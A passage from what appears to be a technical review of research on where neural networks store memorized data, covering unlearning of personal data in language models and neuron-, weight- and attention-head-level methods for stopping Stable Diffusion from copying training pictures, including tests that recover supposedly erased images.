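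**Further training.** If a little extra training brings the forgotten text back, most of it must have survived in the weights. The edited model should be compared with one that never saw the text, because any model will learn it eventually. For whole topics, the difference between the two can be large, as Shilov and colleagues found when they retrained models on biology. *DEPN* and *Private Memorization Editing* do not report this kind of test for the personal data they removed. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), which proposes another method for pruning neurons that leak personal data, cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which forgotten information resurfaced after later changes to a model. A developer who edits a model and then fine-tunes it for a new product could undo the deletion by accident.

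### Whether a successful edit shows the location

These methods can greatly reduce how often a model leaks private details, but that is weak evidence that the edited components stored those details. PME succeeds by writing a new answer into every layer, and GRACE passes the easiest test without changing the weights. Switching off neurons adds nothing new to the model, but even that may only block access to the text.

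A successful edit is stronger evidence when a comparable edit elsewhere in the network fails. Editing the neurons DEPN selected worked better than editing random ones, and the same was true of the weights chosen by each of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' rules, so these searches do find components that matter more than average. In both studies, though, random edits either produced a good part of the effect or came close to matching a rival rule. Showing that the components hold one particular detail would also require evidence that other memorized details survive the edit and that the deleted one doesn't return under new prompts or further training. None of the four main methods has passed all of these tests.

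*LACUNA* (2026) chooses where a model will store certain data before the model trains on it, then uses that model to test unlearning methods. The paper points out that treating the weights selected by one search method as the true location would only measure how well other methods agree with it. Chang and colleagues' planted sentences served a similar purpose, but *LACUNA* also protects general language ability during training and chooses individual weights instead of whole neurons. Developers can use this kind of test to check whether an unlearning method edits the right weights when the location is known. As with the planted sentences, a method that passes could still fail on text that a model memorized without a location chosen in advance.

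## Where image generators store memorized pictures

An edited language model may stop reciting a text in response to some prompts but still produce it in response to others. Image generators have the same weakness, and researchers can test them for it more thoroughly. They search by computer for an input that brings the deleted picture back, instead of trying reworded prompts. Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model for which researchers have a long list of memorized pictures.

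### From caption to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps, often about 50. In training, it learns from pictures to which a known amount of noise has been added:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = √*ᾱ*<sub>t</sub> *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *ᾱ*<sub>t</sub>) ε

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the training picture, ε is random noise, and *ᾱ*<sub>t</sub> shrinks as *t* grows, so *x*<sub>t</sub> becomes noisier. The network receives *x*<sub>t</sub>, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict ε. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and subtracts part of it. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, which another network expands into pixels.

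A separate text encoder turns the caption into an embedding, a list of vectors with one for each token. The embedding influences the picture through cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*) *V*

Each position in the picture supplies a query (a row of *Q*), and each caption token supplies a key and a value (rows of *K* and *V*). A position compares its query with all the keys and takes in a weighted mix of the values. For example, the region where a dog is forming might draw mostly on the token "dog". Each layer has several attention heads, which here carry information from the caption to the picture rather than from earlier words to later ones.

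To make the picture follow the caption more closely, the model also predicts the noise for an empty caption and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

An image generator normally produces different pictures from different starting noise. Given a memorized caption, it either reproduces a training picture almost exactly every time (verbatim memorization) or repeats the picture's composition with small variations, such as the pattern on a phone case (template memorization). Researchers compare the output with the training picture using SSCD, a copy-detection score, and usually count a score above 0.7 as a copy. This criterion resembles extractability for text, with the caption as the prefix. The standard test set has 500 memorized captions, 112 verbatim and 388 template.

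### A few neurons per caption

*Finding NeMo* introduces NeMo, a method for finding the neurons responsible for each copied picture. It searches the network's first seven cross-attention value layers, where a neuron is one column of *V*. In preliminary tests, blocking later value layers hardly affected copying, and blocking key layers often made pictures match their captions less closely.

Maini and colleagues could remove neurons until a classifier's label flipped, but a generated picture has no label. NeMo instead measures how consistently the model begins to denoise:

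1. Run one denoising step from each of ten random starting points, and subtract the starting noise from the predicted noise.
2. Compare the results in pairs with a standard measure of image similarity. The highest similarity is the memorization score. A caption counts as memorized if its score exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.
3. For each neuron, calculate how many standard deviations its activation on the caption lies from its average on ordinary captions. Switch off the neurons more than five away. If the score is still too high, lower this limit by 0.25 and also add each layer's most active neurons, repeating until the score drops below 0.428.
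4. Switch the chosen neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. Keep only those whose return pushes the score above 0.428 again.

NeMo's last step cut the median number of neurons per caption from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim copies and from 674.5 to 21 for template copies. NeMo traced 28 verbatim captions to a single neuron each, and two-thirds of all verbatim captions to five or fewer. About a third of the template captions needed 50 or more neurons.

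Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the median similarity between verbatim copies and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The difference is much clearer than in Wu and colleagues' edit of BERT. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

The neurons are not specific to one picture, however. Two neurons in the first value layer account for 17% of the verbatim captions, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers.

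### Bringing erased pictures back

In *Finding Dori* (2025), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, including NeMo's developers, tested whether NeMo and another method, Wanda, really remove memorized pictures. Wanda zeroes the 1% of weights with the highest scores in certain feed-forward layers. A weight's score is its size multiplied by the strength of its input.

After pruning, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the embedding of a memorized caption by gradient descent to make the model better at denoising the memorized picture. The table gives the share of verbatim pictures that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts. The last row is a control that used pictures the unpruned model had not memorized.

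| | Original caption | 10 steps | 50 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20% | 79% | 99% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 18% | 73% | 91% |
| Pictures never memorized | 0% | 0% | 2% | 25% |

The control is essential because the search can adjust all 59,136 numbers in an embedding, far more than the compressed picture contains. Enough adjustment might therefore make the model draw anything. With 1,000 steps, the researchers did get it to reproduce all 100 ordinary photographs they tried, so they limited the search to 50 steps, which is usually too few for this to happen.

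The pictures returned quickly, which is evidence that they had survived. After NeMo, a single step of the search brought back 73% of them. The search needs the picture itself to calculate each adjustment, so strangers can't use it to discover unknown pictures. It could help someone who already has a picture check whether the model trained on it.

### Different inputs, different neurons

Kowalczuk and colleagues then ran the search for a single picture from 100 random starting embeddings. All 100 ended up reproducing the picture, but they were further apart than when they started.

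At the first denoising step, these embeddings produced activations that differed from one another about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorized pictures. This is unsurprising in the layers NeMo searches, where a value neuron's activation depends only on the embedding, not on the picture being formed. Scattered embeddings will therefore tend to produce scattered activations no matter where the model stores the picture.

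The comparison of selected weights is more informative. For each pair of embeddings, the researchers divided the number of weights that a pruning method selected for both by the number it selected for either. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, partly because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

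For both methods, the weights selected for different embeddings of the same picture overlapped about as much as those selected for captions of different pictures. If the selected weights held the picture, we would expect more overlap between inputs that produce the same picture. The researchers ran NeMo five times, each time on new embeddings that still produced the pictures, but after every round a fresh search for embeddings recovered at least 99% of them.

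Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local, but their results support only the narrower claim that NeMo and Wanda do not find where the picture is stored. The picture could still be stored compactly in another part of the network, which many inputs reach through different neurons. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only the layers that existing pruning methods target, and that self-attention or convolutional layers might show signs of locality.

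### Changing all the weights

Their alternative is to fine-tune the whole network against the inputs that still work:

1. Prune the model and run it on the memorized captions. The results are substitute pictures with similar content that aren't copies.
2. Keep searching for embeddings that make the model copy the originals.
3. Train all the weights to produce the substitutes from those embeddings, while also training on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve general ability.

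After five passes through the data, the 50-step search recovered only 2% of the verbatim pictures. FID, an image quality measure where lower is better, improved slightly from 14.4 to 13.6. After further training on ordinary pictures, the search recovered 3%. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, it recovered 6%, compared with 100% after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

This is the strongest deletion result for image generators here, but it doesn't show that the pictures were spread across all the weights, because training every weight would also change any small group of weights that stored them. Pruning can remove the pictures too, if it zeroes enough weights. When Wanda zeroed 10% of the weights instead of 1%, the search recovered only 1% of the pictures, but FID rose from 16.9 to 37.3.

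### A few attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, looked at whole attention heads instead of neurons. They measured how much the caption changes each head's attention:

*S* = 1 − cos(*A*<sup>c</sup>, *A*<sup>u</sup>)

*A*<sup>c</sup> is the head's grid of attention weights with the caption, and *A*<sup>u</sup> is the grid with an empty caption. *S* is 0 if the caption makes no difference. With memorized captions, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers scored much higher than the rest, while the scores were more even with ordinary captions.

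To test whether these heads contribute to copying, the researchers weakened the three highest-scoring heads in each of the four layers, which reduced copying substantially. Weakening three random heads per layer reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

Their full method removes only the part of a head's output that lies along the direction in which the caption changed it. For example, if a head outputs (3, 1) with the caption and (1, 1) without it, the caption changed the output by (2, 0). The method removes everything in that direction, leaving (0, 1). Setting the same heads' whole output to zero reduced copying equally well, but the pictures matched their captions less closely.

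The table shows the method's average results for all 500 captions when the researchers applied it to different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption.

| Layers changed | Similarity to the original | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
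| 4–15 | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 |

The first four layers are the best place to intervene, and the method hardly affected pictures for ordinary captions. Changing the other 12 layers also more than halved the similarity, but the pictures then fit their captions less well than when the first four were changed. Lian and colleagues point out that an early change also affects everything computed after it, so its large effect doesn't show that the early layers store more.

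On Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, only 32 of the 500 captions still gave a similarity above 0.3. The method lowered the average similarity for those 32 from 0.337 to 0.222. Adding random tokens to the captions lowered it almost as much, to 0.225, but the method's pictures matched their captions better.

The selected heads contained 61.4% of the neurons that NeMo had found, or 77.1% counting only layers 0 to 3. Lian and colleagues interpret this as agreement between the two methods, but they don't compare it with chance. If they selected three of Stable Diffusion 1.4's eight heads in each layer, as in their main experiments, heads chosen at random would contain about 37.5% of the neurons in those layers. The overlap in layers 0 to 3 would then be about twice what chance would give.

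In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) found that memorized captions concentrate attention on certain tokens, which vary by caption, and they weakened attention to those tokens. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered the similarity of verbatim copies from 0.875 to 0.109, but that of template copies only from 0.776 to 0.530. The change can be limited to the heads that attend most strongly to those tokens, but they found that changing every head in the chosen blocks was a strong and simple default. So changing a few heads may be enough to interrupt copying even if other heads are also involved.

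### The picture or the route to it

The head-level method does not answer the objection raised in *Finding Dori*. It changes activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off. Lian and colleagues did not test it against optimized embeddings. It might resist them better than NeMo's pruning does because it chooses heads separately for each input, but an attacker could search for embeddings with the suppression switched on. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own method masks memorized information that may remain in the weights.

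NeMo's developers had similarly suspected that the neurons they found trigger the copying, while other parts of the network, such as convolutional layers, carry it out. The size of a neuron supports this. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a value neuron has 768 incoming weights, one for each number in a token's vector, and it uses the same weights for every caption. Those weights could hardly hold a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, let alone several podcast covers. The 28 pictures that NeMo traced to single neurons must therefore get most of their detail from other weights.

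All three methods therefore find parts of the route from the caption to the picture, but it is still unknown where the picture itself is stored. In the NeMo experiments, switching off neurons in the convolutional layers did not stop the copying. This could mean that these layers don't hold the pictures, or that they hold them redundantly.

Researchers could look for where a picture is stored by taking the fine-tuned model that no longer copies, restoring its original weights one group at a time, and repeating the 50-step search. If restoring a group brought back one picture and no others, that group would be a good candidate for where the picture is stored.

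Blocking the route may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only written captions. But if the company publishes the weights, users can supply any embedding.
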